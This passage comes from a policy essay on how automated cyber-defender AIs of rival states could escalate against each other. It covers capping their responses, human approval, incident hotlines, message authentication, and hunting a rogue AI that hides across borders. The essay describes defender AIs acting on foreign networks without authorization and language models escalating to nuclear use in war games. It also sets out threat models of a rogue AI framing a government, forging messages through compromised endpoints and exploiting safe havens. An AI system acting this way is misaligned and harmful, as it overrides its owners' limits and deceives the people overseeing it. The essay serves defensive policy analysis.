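A moderate-sounding rule can still produce a ratio above 1. Suppose each defender answers with three quarters of the damage it estimates it has suffered. If it overestimates that damage by 50%, perhaps because it counts deleted files as lost before anyone has checked the backups, the ratio is 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1.13.

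People make a similar mistake. In *Two Eyes for an Eye* (Shergill et al., 2003), pairs of volunteers took turns pressing on each other's fingers and were told to match the force they had just felt. On average the force rose by more than a third at each turn, because a push feels weaker to the person giving it. A software defender may also do more damage than it suffered, though through a different mechanism, because it has full records of the damage to its own network and only a partial view of the damage it does abroad.

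More defenders can also mean a higher ratio. If a countermeasure damages machines in two countries and each country's defender responds at a ratio of 0.6, the combined ratio is 1.2, provided that later responses spread in the same way. But a defender that holds back in half of cases for lack of evidence halves its average ratio. Exchanges may also weaken as they continue, because each attack reveals a flaw that the victim can repair. How much this helps depends on how quickly the attacking system can find another flaw.

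Politicians may raise the ratio during a crisis. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* describes a scenario in which leaders write their red lines into the software of their drone fleets, then tighten them during negotiations to look tough. One violation triggers an automatic attack, which crosses a deeper red line on the other side. Leaders who try to reverse the process find it difficult and look weak to their own public.

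Some governments may want to build in a severe automatic response. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, describe a "cyber dead hand", a system that would retaliate without human input if an enemy killed a country's leaders or cut the country off from the internet. They think it would appeal most to smaller powers that cannot afford nuclear weapons, and that states will be under pressure to field such systems before fully testing them.

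### The stock market crash of 6 May 2010

Automated traders once reacted to each other in a similar spiral, and a five-second trading pause helped to end it. On 6 May 2010, an unsettled day in American markets, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, on the S&P 500 share index. The US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission reconstructed the events in a joint report that September.

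The company's program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders' programs bought contracts and rapidly sold them on to one another, which raised the volume and made the company's program sell faster. In 14 seconds from 2:45:13 that afternoon, the high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their combined holdings. By then the price had fallen more than 5% in under five minutes.

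At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's system automatically stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. Selling pressure eased, buyers returned and the price began to recover. But the pause covered only the futures. Many individual shares kept falling for several more minutes, and some sold for a cent. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from their earlier levels.

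False signals may have contributed to the crash. Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, pleaded guilty in 2016 to fraud and to placing orders he intended to cancel, which exaggerated how much traders wanted to sell. US prosecutors said these orders contributed to the crash, but how much they did remains disputed.

The comparison with rival defenders is imperfect, and most of the differences leave the defenders worse off. The Chicago exchange could stop every trader in the contract at once, but no one has that power over two governments' systems. Exchanges could also cancel bad trades, whereas no one can undo the harm a blackout has done. Even a short pause gave the market time to correct itself, because falling prices attract bargain hunters. Five seconds without attacks would not help two defenders unless someone used the time to change their instructions.

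Pauses can also backfire. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that halted share trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. Investors who saw a halt coming had a reason to sell before it. The market closed early on two of the first four trading days, and the regulator suspended the rule within a week. A truce that starts only when an exchange of attacks between defenders reaches a published size might similarly encourage each owner to strike before the truce begins.

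### Scharre's "flash war"

The defence analyst Paul Scharre drew on the 2010 crash in his book *Army of None* (2018) to describe a "flash war", in which autonomous weapons escalate a conflict faster than people can intervene. Each military wants faster machines because it fears that the slower side will lose. Each keeps its software secret, so nobody can test how two rival systems will react to each other. A stock exchange can halt trading, but no comparable authority can halt a war. Dubber and Lazar also cite Scharre's point that software agents can copy themselves and strike without the fuel, ammunition and maintenance that limit physical weapons.

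The argument is stronger for exchanges inside computer networks than for the start of a major war. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* contends that leaders would never put AI in charge of nuclear decisions, because elected leaders would face a public outcry and authoritarian leaders are even less willing to give up such power. If that is right, a flash war between defenders would not escalate to nuclear missiles unless people decided to launch them.

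But those people would wake to damage that the rival's system really had caused. Each government would then think the other more likely to strike, perhaps so likely that holding back no longer looked like the better choice. An automatic exchange can change what the people deciding on war believe, even though Schelling was right that wars need decisions.

### Language models in simulated crises

In an early test of how readily language models escalate conflicts, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five models that are now obsolete, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, run invented nations in a war game. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly and unpredictably. Some entered arms races, which in rare cases led to nuclear use.

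*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) found the same tendency in newer models. It set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against each other as leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides simultaneously chose from a list of actions ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each also announced an intention, which did not have to match its action. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but they never made a concession or withdrew. All-out nuclear attacks were rare but did occur.

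In Payne's games, the simulation occasionally replaced a model's chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only that model knew the change was accidental. Its opponent was in the position of the neighbour's defender, which can record an attack but not the reason for it. GPT-5.2's win rate rose from 0% in games without a time limit to 75% in games with one, while Claude's fell from 100% to 33%. Payne reports that one model that had seemed passive became willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when it faced defeat by a deadline. An owner who tested a defender only without deadlines could badly misjudge it.

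*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on single decisions in 151 scenarios and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Gemini chose not to escalate more often than any other model, in 58% of its answers, but it also chose actual nuclear use most often, in 1.9%. When asked the same escalation question five times, a model gave the same answer every time for only 43% of the questions.

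Small changes in a prompt's wording can also change what a model recommends. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) put nine models in the same position in a nuclear game and changed only the language of the prompt. Some recommended a strike far less often in Japanese than in English.

None of these experiments tested a defender AI. A deployed defender decides whether to cut a connection or isolate a machine, while the experiments offered choices that no responsible owner would give it. Each of Payne's games also had a winner, whereas two governments hunting the same rogue AI can both win or both lose. Human players are not always calm either, although Lamparth and colleagues found that models were more aggressive than national security experts in a US-China war game that Payne summarises.

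The inconsistency is the finding most likely to hold in other settings. If a defender responds differently to the same situation on different days, its owner cannot learn its ratio from a few tests. Owners would be safer enforcing limits outside the model, by withholding the passwords, tools and network connections it would need to exceed them.

### Keeping defenders on their own networks

A defender that may act freely only on its owner's network can still isolate machines, cancel passwords, refuse traffic and restore backups at full speed. Few of these actions harm a rival, so the defender's ratio is close to zero, and the chain that began at the power company would have ended there. The boundary should follow ownership or a contract, because a boundary at the national border would let the home defender break into a foreign firm's computers just because they were in the capital.

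This limit lets a real rogue AI keep attacking from servers that the defender may not touch. The defender can make each attempt less likely to succeed but can't reduce the number of attempts. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the rogue AI makes ten a day, it has a 63% chance of getting in within ten days.

The US Defense Department judged that disadvantage too great. In its 2018 cyber strategy, it called on the military to "defend forward", which means disrupting hostile activity at its source, outside American networks. Most private companies can't choose to do this, because laws against unauthorised access already bar them from other people's computers. In 2017 the congressman Tom Graves introduced a bill to let American victims of hacking enter an attacker's computers in some circumstances, but it never became law. Its opponents feared that companies would hit the wrong target,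 as the home defender did when it wiped the clinics' server.

### Smaller and slower responses

An owner who insists on automatic acts abroad can limit their size. A fixed cap on each response can still leave the exchange running forever. For example, if both defenders have a ratio of 1.1 and a cap of 1.5, their responses reach the cap on the fifth turn and continue at that size. A cap proportional to the damage received works better, because limiting each response to half that damage brings the total down to 1. A limit on each defender's total response during the incident would also end the exchange, since a defender that had used up its allowance could only block.

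A cap that lets a defender disable only fifty servers makes little sense against a rogue AI running on a thousand, because the AI can replace those fifty while the defender waits for permission to continue. People who rely on the fear of retaliation also object that an attacker who knows the cap knows the most it can lose. Baliga and colleagues, for instance, want strong retaliation when the culprit is clear. But a cap on automatic responses still lets ministers order more once they are sure, so it weakens deterrence only a little unless an enemy could stop them from giving the order. Some states might want a dead hand, a system that retaliates automatically, for that case.

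Delay does more harm the faster the rogue AI spreads. Waiting an hour multiplies its copies by 64 if they double every ten minutes, but adds only about 3% if they double once a day. When the Slammer worm spread in January 2003, the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds at first, and over 90% of vulnerable machines were infected within ten minutes, so any noticeable delay would have been too long. But Slammer was tiny. A 500-gigabyte AI model would need over an hour to copy itself over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, though it could send out small attack programs much faster.

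Owners can reduce the drawbacks by delaying only a defender's actions abroad and letting it block immediately at home. With a four-hour delay on each action abroad, ten successive responses would take 40 hours, long enough for officials to find the clinics' server and telephone the neighbour. If the delay applies to every action abroad from the start, neither side has a reason to rush to act before a threshold is reached, as Chinese investors did in 2016.

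### Human approval for acts abroad

The next step is to require a person to approve each act on a foreign machine. *Advancing human control of military AI*, published by the Brookings Institution in September 2026, includes two proposals on human control, one by Brookings senior fellow Melanie Sisson and one by Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai. According to Baptista and Chen, Sisson argues that only humans should have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Sisson's reason is that the victim might struggle to tell an accidental attack from an ordered one, the same difficulty the ministers faced in January.

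Jiang's red lines would forbid AI from deciding on the use of nuclear weapons or attacking nuclear command systems by itself. Jiang also wants a military hotline for AI incidents and protection for infrastructure such as energy, finance and healthcare. These red lines limit what a country's own AI may do, unlike those in the drone scenario, which define when the AI should attack.

The proposals would need careful wording to prevent the chain of automatic responses at the power company. If the rule covers only "starting" an attack, an owner can say that its defender was answering one. A rule limited to important infrastructure also works only if the defender knows what a foreign server is for, and the home defender did not know this. A ban on entering or altering any foreign machine without approval would be less precise, but a defender could follow it reliably.

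If a rogue AI occupies 1,000 foreign machines and ten officers split the requests, spending five minutes on each, approval takes more than eight hours. The officers could approve a whole operation at once, but the more they approve in advance, the closer they come to restoring automatic responses. They might also approve requests without reading them. Replying to Sisson in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, an earlier collection from the same US-Chinese dialogue, Sun Chenghao warns that in many systems nominally under human control, people only give formal approval and have little real chance to intervene.

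Jiang wants both governments to define "meaningful human control" together, so that they can't use the same words to excuse different amounts of autonomy. Jiang concedes in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies* that working out what the phrase means in practice will require more research on actual military systems. One practical test would be for supervisors to include some deliberately faulty requests among those that officers review. If the officers approve every request, including the faulty ones, their control is not meaningful.

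Some officials found approval too slow even when humans ran the operations. President Obama's 2012 directive on cyber operations required review by several agencies and, for the most serious acts, by the president. President Trump replaced it in 2018 with rules that gave military commanders more freedom, and his national security adviser, John Bolton, said the old rules had constrained the United States. As of 2026, neither Washington nor Beijing has publicly endorsed the proposals by Sisson and Jiang. Baptista and Chen note Trump's warning that broad restraints on AI could give China an advantage.

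Human control may also weaken deterrence. Payne cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because people have less power to call them off. But that would also make it harder to call off a mistaken response to a staged attack.

### Nuclear command systems

Hardly anyone publicly opposes keeping AI away from decisions to launch nuclear weapons. Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans must keep control of these decisions. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, takes this agreement as evidence of a growing international consensus. The head of the UN's disarmament research institute, quoted in the South China Morning Post, says that countries broadly agree on keeping AI out of nuclear command and control.

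Defender AIs create a different danger, because one could enter a rival's nuclear command network while chasing an intruder, even if no one had asked it to make decisions about nuclear weapons. The rival might conclude that someone was trying to blind it before a first strike. Colin Kahl, also replying to Sisson in the earlier collection, proposes a mutual pledge never to use AI to interfere with the other side's nuclear command systems. This is stricter than Sisson's later proposal, which would still let a person order such an attack. Military planners who hope to disable an enemy's missiles before launch therefore have more reason to object to Kahl's pledge.

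A defender needs to know which machines to avoid, and no government will give its rival a list of them. Sun points out that some satellite links and missiles serve both nuclear and conventional forces, so even a complete list of purely nuclear systems would omit them. The safer rule is to keep automatic responses out of all foreign military networks. This would protect a rogue AI inside such a network from foreign defenders, but it would weaken defense little, because the network's owner has every reason to remove the AI and would never have let a foreign defender in to help.

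### What one side can do alone

Neither government can easily check whether the other's defender obeys any of these limits. Lonergan (2026) notes in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that the AI dialogue and communication channel the two governments agreed to that September have no means of verification or enforcement. Kahl adds that the openness needed to prove compliance could expose weaknesses to spies.

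Restraint can still help a country whose rival shows none, because an exchange fades whenever the two sides' response ratios multiply to less than 1. Suppose the home defender answers every act with 1.4 times its size and the neighbour's defender answers with 0.6 times. The product is 0.84, so the exchange dies out, but only after the neighbour has suffered 8.75 times the damage of the original act. If the neighbour's defender only blocked, the neighbour would suffer a single response, 1.4 times the size of the original act. If it matched the home defender's ratio, the damage would keep growing on both sides.

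This assumes that the home defender is only reacting. If its government had decided to attack regardless of what the neighbour did, the neighbour's restraint would not stop it, and the neighbour might need to strike back. The neighbour's ministers can decide themselves whether to strike back, once they have some evidence of whether their rival is reacting or had already decided to attack.

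## Warning a rival and checking its account

A warning is useful only if it arrives before the other side retaliates and the receiver can check both the sender and the account. If the neighbour's defender had malfunctioned in January, its owners could have told the ministers early that morning. The ministers would then have had one explanation to consider when they met at noon, but they would still have needed a reason to believe it.

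### What should trigger a warning

Organisations like to understand an incident before they report it. OpenAI took 83 days to tell Australia about the Medicare intrusion, partly because it wanted to give a full account. If a defender waits for a full account before warning a rival, the warning will usually come too late. The trigger for a warning should therefore be an event that a duty officer can recognise without knowing its cause.

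The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to a rule of this kind in 1971. Each would immediately notify the other of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war. Each would also report signs of interference with its missile warning systems. Including unexplained incidents was sensible because an officer did not have to wait for an investigation before giving notice. Defender AIs might use a similar list.

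| Event | Who notices first | What the first notice can say |
|---|---|---|
| A defender alters a foreign machine without approval | Its owner | Which network, when, and whether the defender has stopped |
| An owner loses control of a defender or of the keys that command it | Its owner | The time after which its actions may not be the owner's |
| An attack carries the marks of a rival's defender | The victim | What the attacker damaged and which records the rival should save |
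| Someone finds a rogue AI | Whoever finds it | What the AI is doing and where it last appeared |

A government that reports its own mistakes gives a rival something to complain about. Suppose the retaliation a notice would prevent is 50 times as bad for the government as the embarrassment of sending it. The government should then send the notice whenever there is more than a 2% chance that silence would lead to retaliation. With such a low threshold, most notices will concern incidents that would not have led to retaliation, but staff on both sides will still have to read them carefully.

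### Who sends it and what it contains

The duty officer should have authority to send the first notice without asking a minister. A political message can follow once the ministers are awake. The receiver needs a staffed desk, which Australia lacked when OpenAI's email arrived.

The neighbour could have kept its first notice in January very short. It could have written that one of its defenders had crossed the border at 2:10 while following an intruder, and that nobody had authorised the crossing. It could have added that the defender's owners had stopped it at 3:00, did not yet know what it had damaged, and would write again by 7:00.

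Tianjiao Jiang has proposed a military hotline for AI incidents that would carry messages like this, in case automatic responses escalate too fast for people to intervene. One government could use the line to tell the other that an unusual operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis*. An honest government will often be able to say only that it is investigating. A guilty one that wants to gain time will say the same, so the notice should include a deadline for the next message.

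A military hotline would reach people who can order forces to stand down. But a company may own the defender that caused the trouble, and the victim may be a power company, so the officers at each end would also need a quick way to reach civilian engineers.

### What both sides refrain from doing

A notice should start a pause on terms the two governments have already agreed. For 24 hours, say, neither side's defender would touch a machine in the other country, and neither government would publicly accuse the other. Both would preserve their records. Each could still block traffic, disconnect machines and make repairs at home. The 1971 agreement included a vaguer promise by each side to act in ways that made misinterpretation less likely.

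A guilty neighbour could use the pause to destroy evidence, although it could not reach records that third parties hold. A rogue AI could also attack again during the pause. If any new attack automatically ended the pause, the AI could end it whenever it liked. A new attack should instead lead to a new notice and more questions, and only the ministers should be able to end the pause.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

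The United States and China have agreed to set up an incident channel but have published hardly any rules for it. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed an alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September 2026. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the proposal left out controls on chip exports and that Beijing had not yet said whether it would accept. According to Now Finance's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*, Bessent also told CNBC he wanted protocols for runaway agents as well as hostile groups, which suggests he had something like a rogue AI in mind.

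Trump and Xi approved the channel at their Washington summit, and the White House announced it on 25 September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical, though the White House calls AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it. Both governments promise a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that they also agreed to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries. The AI channel is therefore probably not the military hotline that Jiang wanted.

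Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House did not define an incident. Berkowitz (2026) writes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear what each side would tell the other. The original American proposal covered incidents that threaten national security, a threshold that could miss the start of an exchange between defenders. For example, the loss of the clinics' server did not threaten national security, but the neighbour's defender still struck back.

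Bessent gave more detail in a speech on 10 November. He expected the two countries to share methods of testing AI models and to create a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that each government would quickly notify the other of serious incidents involving its own models. If the channel is limited to those incidents, it would suit an owner whose defender has malfunctioned, but it would be less useful to the ministers in January, who did not know whose model had attacked them.

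EconoTimes also found nothing public about who would staff the channel or what either side should do after an alert. An analysis from Fudan University in May, citing Reuters, said that the two countries were coordinating on AI issues mainly through their trade negotiators. Those teams talk often, which helps, but they do not command any defender AIs, and a tariff dispute might interrupt their contacts just when one side needed to send a warning.

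Christopher LaRoche criticised the plan in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. According to EconoTimes's summary, he argues that the two countries have no shared criteria for which incidents warrant notice and no common understanding of how to respond, so one could mistake a technical event for an attack. The criticism is fair, but these gaps may be temporary. Washington and Moscow opened their direct link in 1963 with little guidance beyond that it was for emergencies, and it took them eight more years to agree on which incidents they had to report. Experts interviewed for *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) thought the two countries could agree on communication protocols despite the mistrust. Detailed common rules could still face a political obstacle, because Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, has said that dialogue must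 not drift toward global governance, and he might see such rules as a step in that direction.

Both governments had said they would hold the next exchange in their AI dialogue by the end of November, but it is unclear whether they did. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Xi called for closer communication on AI's security risks, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that Trump told NBC both leaders favoured "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed a definition. The next day Bessent described an agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. His remarks, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026),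 did not mention the incident channel.

On 24 November, the Caixin opinion article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next dialogue as set for that month. By early December there were no public reports of a separate session or a working channel. The governments may regard the Shenzhen summit as the promised exchange. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

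### A line that worked and a call that China refused

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took about half a day to reach Washington in full. The two governments opened a direct link the following August. The link, popularly called the "red telephone", was a teleprinter. Written messages gave leaders time to think and avoided mistakes by interpreters working at speed. Each side wrote in its own language, and the receiver translated. The link also had a backup radio circuit in case the cable was damaged, as it was when a Finnish farmer ploughed through it.

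The link proved useful in June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, and the US Navy sent aircraft towards it from a carrier. President Johnson told the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, where the aircraft were going and why. Soviet ships were shadowing the American fleet, so Moscow had some way to check whether the aircraft did what Johnson said. Kosygin also had good reason to read the message, because neither leader wanted their own forces drawn into the war.

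The United States had less success with China after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina on 4 February 2023. The Pentagon immediately requested a secure call between the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, and the Chinese defence minister, Wei Fenghe. China refused, and its defence ministry later said the United States had not created the proper atmosphere for talks. The two defence ministries had had a telephone link since 2008, so equipment was not the obstacle. Beijing had already cancelled several military talks in August 2022 over Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, and it seems to have used cutting contact as a form of protest. Taking the call might also have looked like accepting the shootdown.

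An incident channel should start with text, because a written notice can arrive even if the other government won't agree to talk. The receiving desk should send a receipt that commits its government to nothing. China's refusal is also a reason not to treat an unanswered call as a sign of guilt. In January, the neighbour's leaders might refuse to talk just because the accusation angered them.

### The hoax call of November 2008

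A forged message can do more harm than no message. On 28 November 2008, while Indian commandos were still fighting gunmen in Mumbai, a man claiming to be Pranab Mukherjee, India's foreign minister, telephoned Pakistan's president, Asif Ali Zardari. The caller threatened military action unless Pakistan acted against those responsible for the attack. Pakistan put its air force on high alert. According to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, which revealed the hoax a week later, Zardari's staff had skipped some of the usual checks because of the crisis.

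The caller also tried to reach the US secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice, but her staff carried out their checks and did not put him through. When Rice contacted the real Mukherjee about the threat, he said he had never made it. Pakistan's information minister still insisted the call was genuine, because the caller ID had shown an official number at India's foreign ministry. In 2009 Dawn identified the caller as Omar Saeed Sheikh, a militant imprisoned in Pakistan over the murder of the American journalist Daniel Pearl.

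The provocation came from someone who had no army and, if Dawn was right, was confined. It worked as far as it did because Zardari already had reason to expect an Indian threat that week. The same call in a quiet month would probably have puzzled him. The call also came when his staff were least inclined to follow procedure, so a check meant for crises must be quick enough that nobody is tempted to skip it.

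### Confirming that a message is real

Rice's call to Mukherjee was an improvised version of a *call-back*, in which the receiver hangs up and contacts the supposed sender on a number that the two governments exchanged beforehand. The incoming number is weak evidence of who is calling, and so is a familiar voice now that AI can imitate one. A call-back takes a few minutes and would have exposed the hoax before any aircraft took off.

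*Pre-shared keys* serve the same purpose for text. Officials from the two governments meet in advance and exchange a long secret number, the key. The sender's equipment calculates a short code from the key and the message, and sends it with the text. The receiver's equipment repeats the calculation. If someone changed a word or wrote the message without the key, the codes will not match. With a code of 128 binary digits, a forger's guess would have about one chance in 3.4 × 10³⁸ of being right.

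Someone could still record a genuine message and send it again during a later crisis. To prevent this, the receiver can issue a random number and require the sender to include it in the message before calculating the code. The 1963 link already relied on secrets exchanged in advance. Each side delivered tapes to the other for decoding its messages, and someone without the right tape would have struggled to send anything that decoded into sensible text.

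### If a rogue AI has compromised an endpoint

These methods show that a message came from equipment that holds the key. If a rogue AI controls that equipment, it can send false messages that pass every check. It may also be able to change or delete genuine messages before an officer sees them. OpenAI's agents stole a signing key in July 2026, so governments should plan for a similar theft from their own systems.

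Keeping the key on a separate device with no network connection helps. The device should display the message on its own screen for an officer to read before approving it. The receiver needs similar equipment. It also needs human translators, because an AI translation program is part of the endpoint too, and a rogue AI that controlled it could turn an apology into a threat without changing the original text.

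A second route gives more protection if it shares nothing with the first. If a rogue AI has a 5% chance of controlling each of two independent routes, it has a 0.25% chance of controlling both. If both routes depend on the same telephone company, the figure could be close to 5%. The safest second route may be a diplomat the foreign ministry's officials already know, who walks there with a paper copy. That might take an hour, which is acceptable if both defenders are only blocking attacks at home.

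Regular test messages would reveal a broken line, and operators of the Washington-Moscow link sent them around the clock. But a rogue AI that controlled an endpoint could answer routine tests correctly and still hold back a real warning. Staff should therefore sometimes use the second route to confirm which tests the other side received.

Governments can also limit the harm from a successful forgery by making it a rule that no message, however well authenticated, is enough by itself to justify an attack or to open a network to a rival's defender. Under that rule, a false threat might still put forces on alert, as it did in 2008, and a false reassurance might slow an investigation, but neither could start a war without further evidence.

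### Why a denial proves little

Once the ministers know that a message came from the neighbour, they have to decide whether to believe it. In January the neighbour denied involvement within hours. Suppose a government would deny involvement 95% of the time if its system did the damage, and 99% of the time if it did not. The denial then lowers the ministers' estimate of the probability that the neighbour's system was responsible from 62% to 61%.

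The United States received such a denial in 2016. On 31 October, the Obama administration used a channel originally built for nuclear notifications to tell Moscow about malicious activity from servers in Russia against American election systems. Russia acknowledged the message the next day and denied the accusation after the election. Although the channel worked, Washington learned almost nothing from the denial, because an innocent government would have said the same.

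The ministers can learn more from a denial if the neighbour supports it with evidence that a guilty government would find hard to produce. They could ask for the defender's activity logs from the night of the outage and compare them with a neutral country's traffic records, which the neighbour has not seen. An innocent neighbour has matching logs but may refuse to share them because they contain secrets. The table shows how the ministers' estimate of 62% would change, assuming that a guilty neighbour has a 5% chance of producing logs that match.

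| Chance that an innocent neighbour shares its logs | Estimate of guilt after matching logs | Estimate of guilt after no matching logs |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 29% | 66% |
| 50% | 14% | 76% |
| 90% | 8% | 94% |

In the middle row, a refusal raises the estimate to just above 75%, the level at which the ministers would retaliate. They could attack an innocent neighbour for keeping a secret. Before they treat a refusal as evidence, they need to ask how much an innocent government would lose by sharing. The same applies if the neighbour blames a rogue AI but will not open its records.

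### Admissions and help

The neighbour might instead admit that its defender caused the outage but say that nobody ordered it. A government that had ordered the attack could tell the same story to escape punishment, so the timing of the admission matters. Suppose the ministers think an order and a malfunction equally likely. If 40% of governments whose system had malfunctioned would report it before the victim complained, but only 5% of deliberate attackers would, an early report raises the probability of a malfunction to 89%. An admission made only after an accusation doesn't help the neighbour's case. Suppose that, among governments that stayed quiet until accused, 80% of those with a malfunction and 60% of deliberate attackers would then tell this story. The probability of a malfunction is then about 46%, slightly below the initial 50%, because governments with a malfunction are more likely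 than attackers to have spoken up sooner.

An early admission is believable partly because it exposes the government making it to blame. According to Now Finance, Bessent said that OpenAI's management, not a group of agents, was responsible for the Hugging Face incident. A government that disclosed an incident involving its own model could expect a rival to hold it responsible in a similar way. If rivals punish every admission as harshly as a deliberate attack, governments will make few admissions.

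Help in stopping an attack can be better evidence than an explanation if it comes while the attack is still doing damage. The neighbour could cancel stolen passwords, shut down servers on its territory or show the ministers' engineers how to block its defender. Such help would deprive a deliberate attacker of some of what it hoped to gain. Once the substations are down and the files are gone, a guilty government gives up less by helping, so the help is weaker evidence.

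If the neighbour helps by switching off its defender and the attack stops at the same moment, the ministers should be careful about concluding that the defender was responsible. A rogue AI trying to frame the neighbour might notice the shutdown and stop its attack then. The defender's own logs and the neutral traffic records would be better evidence than the timing.

### What the evidence would reveal

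Logs from a defender can show which software flaws it knows about and which networks it watches. Logs that clear the neighbour of causing January's outage might also show that it had been spying on a dozen other companies. Talks can also reveal sensitive information. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reported that former American officials valued AI safety talks partly for what Washington could learn about Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities. A Chinese official who read that would have good reason to disclose as little as possible.

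Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive, EconoTimes reports. During an incident, the ministers could ask the neighbour whether the defender contacted a particular address between two and four in the morning, without demanding the whole log. This would reveal their suspicions and might help a guilty neighbour prepare an answer. The ministers could make that harder by asking about ten periods when only two mattered.

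Cryptography can help with records that a government will share only in part. A *hash function* turns a file of any size into a short string that changes if anyone alters the file. The neighbour could regularly give a neutral party such a string, calculated from its defender's logs, without sharing the logs. If it adds random digits to each entry, hashes the entries separately and combines the results, it can later reveal one entry and prove that it belonged to the original log. A guilty government could no longer rewrite its logs undetected after an accusation. It could still have recorded false entries from the start, and a rogue AI that had taken over the defender might have done so without the owners' knowledge.

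Whether an innocent neighbour should open its logs depends on what it expects to happen if it refuses. If refusal would raise the chance of retaliation by 40 percentage points, and retaliation would do the neighbour 3 units of harm, sharing is worthwhile as long as the secrets are worth less than 1.2 units. Some of those secrets would soon lose their value anyway. A government can usually repair a revealed weakness in its own defender within days, but revealing a list of the foreign networks it has entered would cause trouble for much longer.

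## Removing a rogue AI from networks that rival defenders do not share

Suppose the two governments agree by February that a rogue AI staged the January outage. Nobody retaliates, but copies of the AI are still running on servers in both countries. Each government can search its own networks, but neither wants the other's defender inside them.

### How distrust creates a safe haven

A rogue AI can have a safe haven without anyone meaning to protect it. A defender restricted to its owner's network has to stop when a copy of the AI moves to a network abroad, and that network's owner may not know the copy is there.

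The home engineers could share what they know with the neighbour, but this information, like a defender's logs, could reveal what the home country monitors and which flaws it has yet to fix. The official who must approve sharing it will be blamed if the neighbour misuses it, but probably not if copies of the AI survive abroad.

A neighbour that does receive the warning may dismiss it as a pretext. The United States and China both cite security when they restrict each other's technology. Xiao recounts that China's National Vulnerability Database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and that Alibaba then banned the model internally. The United States has restricted imports of Chinese humanoid robots and power inverters on cybersecurity grounds. Some of these concerns may be justified. But a Chinese official told by Washington that a rogue AI is running inside China's largest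 cloud company could easily take the warning for an attempt to drive away the company's customers.

Companies own most of the machines, and they have reasons not to report a rogue AI. A cloud company that reports one on its servers may lose business, and its lawyers may not know who would be liable for the damage. Experts convened by the Federation of American Scientists in 2025 said that responsibility for harm from AI failures is often ambiguous. They also described AI companies' information sharing with the US government as voluntary and episodic.

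Some havens have little to do with rivalry. Scam centres in Myanmar pay local militias and operate with impunity, and a rogue AI posing as a criminal gang might buy the same protection. The AI would need to negotiate very skilfully, and a militia that discovered it was dealing with an AI might try to seize it.

### Why the weaker defender decides the outcome

Suppose a rogue AI has 1,000 copies in each of two networks, A and B. Each day, the number of copies in each network grows by 20%. A's defender then removes 50% of the copies in its network, and B's defender removes 10%. After that, 5% of the surviving copies in each network move to the other. These numbers are illustrative.

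Without movement, A's copies would shrink to 0.6 times their number each day (1.2 × 0.5), and B's would grow to 1.08 times theirs (1.2 × 0.9). With movement, the next day's numbers are

A: 0.57 × A + 0.054 × B

B: 0.03 × A + 1.026 × B.

The total falls from 2,000 to about 1,410 on the fourth day, and A's officials might believe they are winning. It then rises, passing 2,000 again on the nineteenth day. In the long run it grows by about 3% a day, with nine in ten copies in network B.

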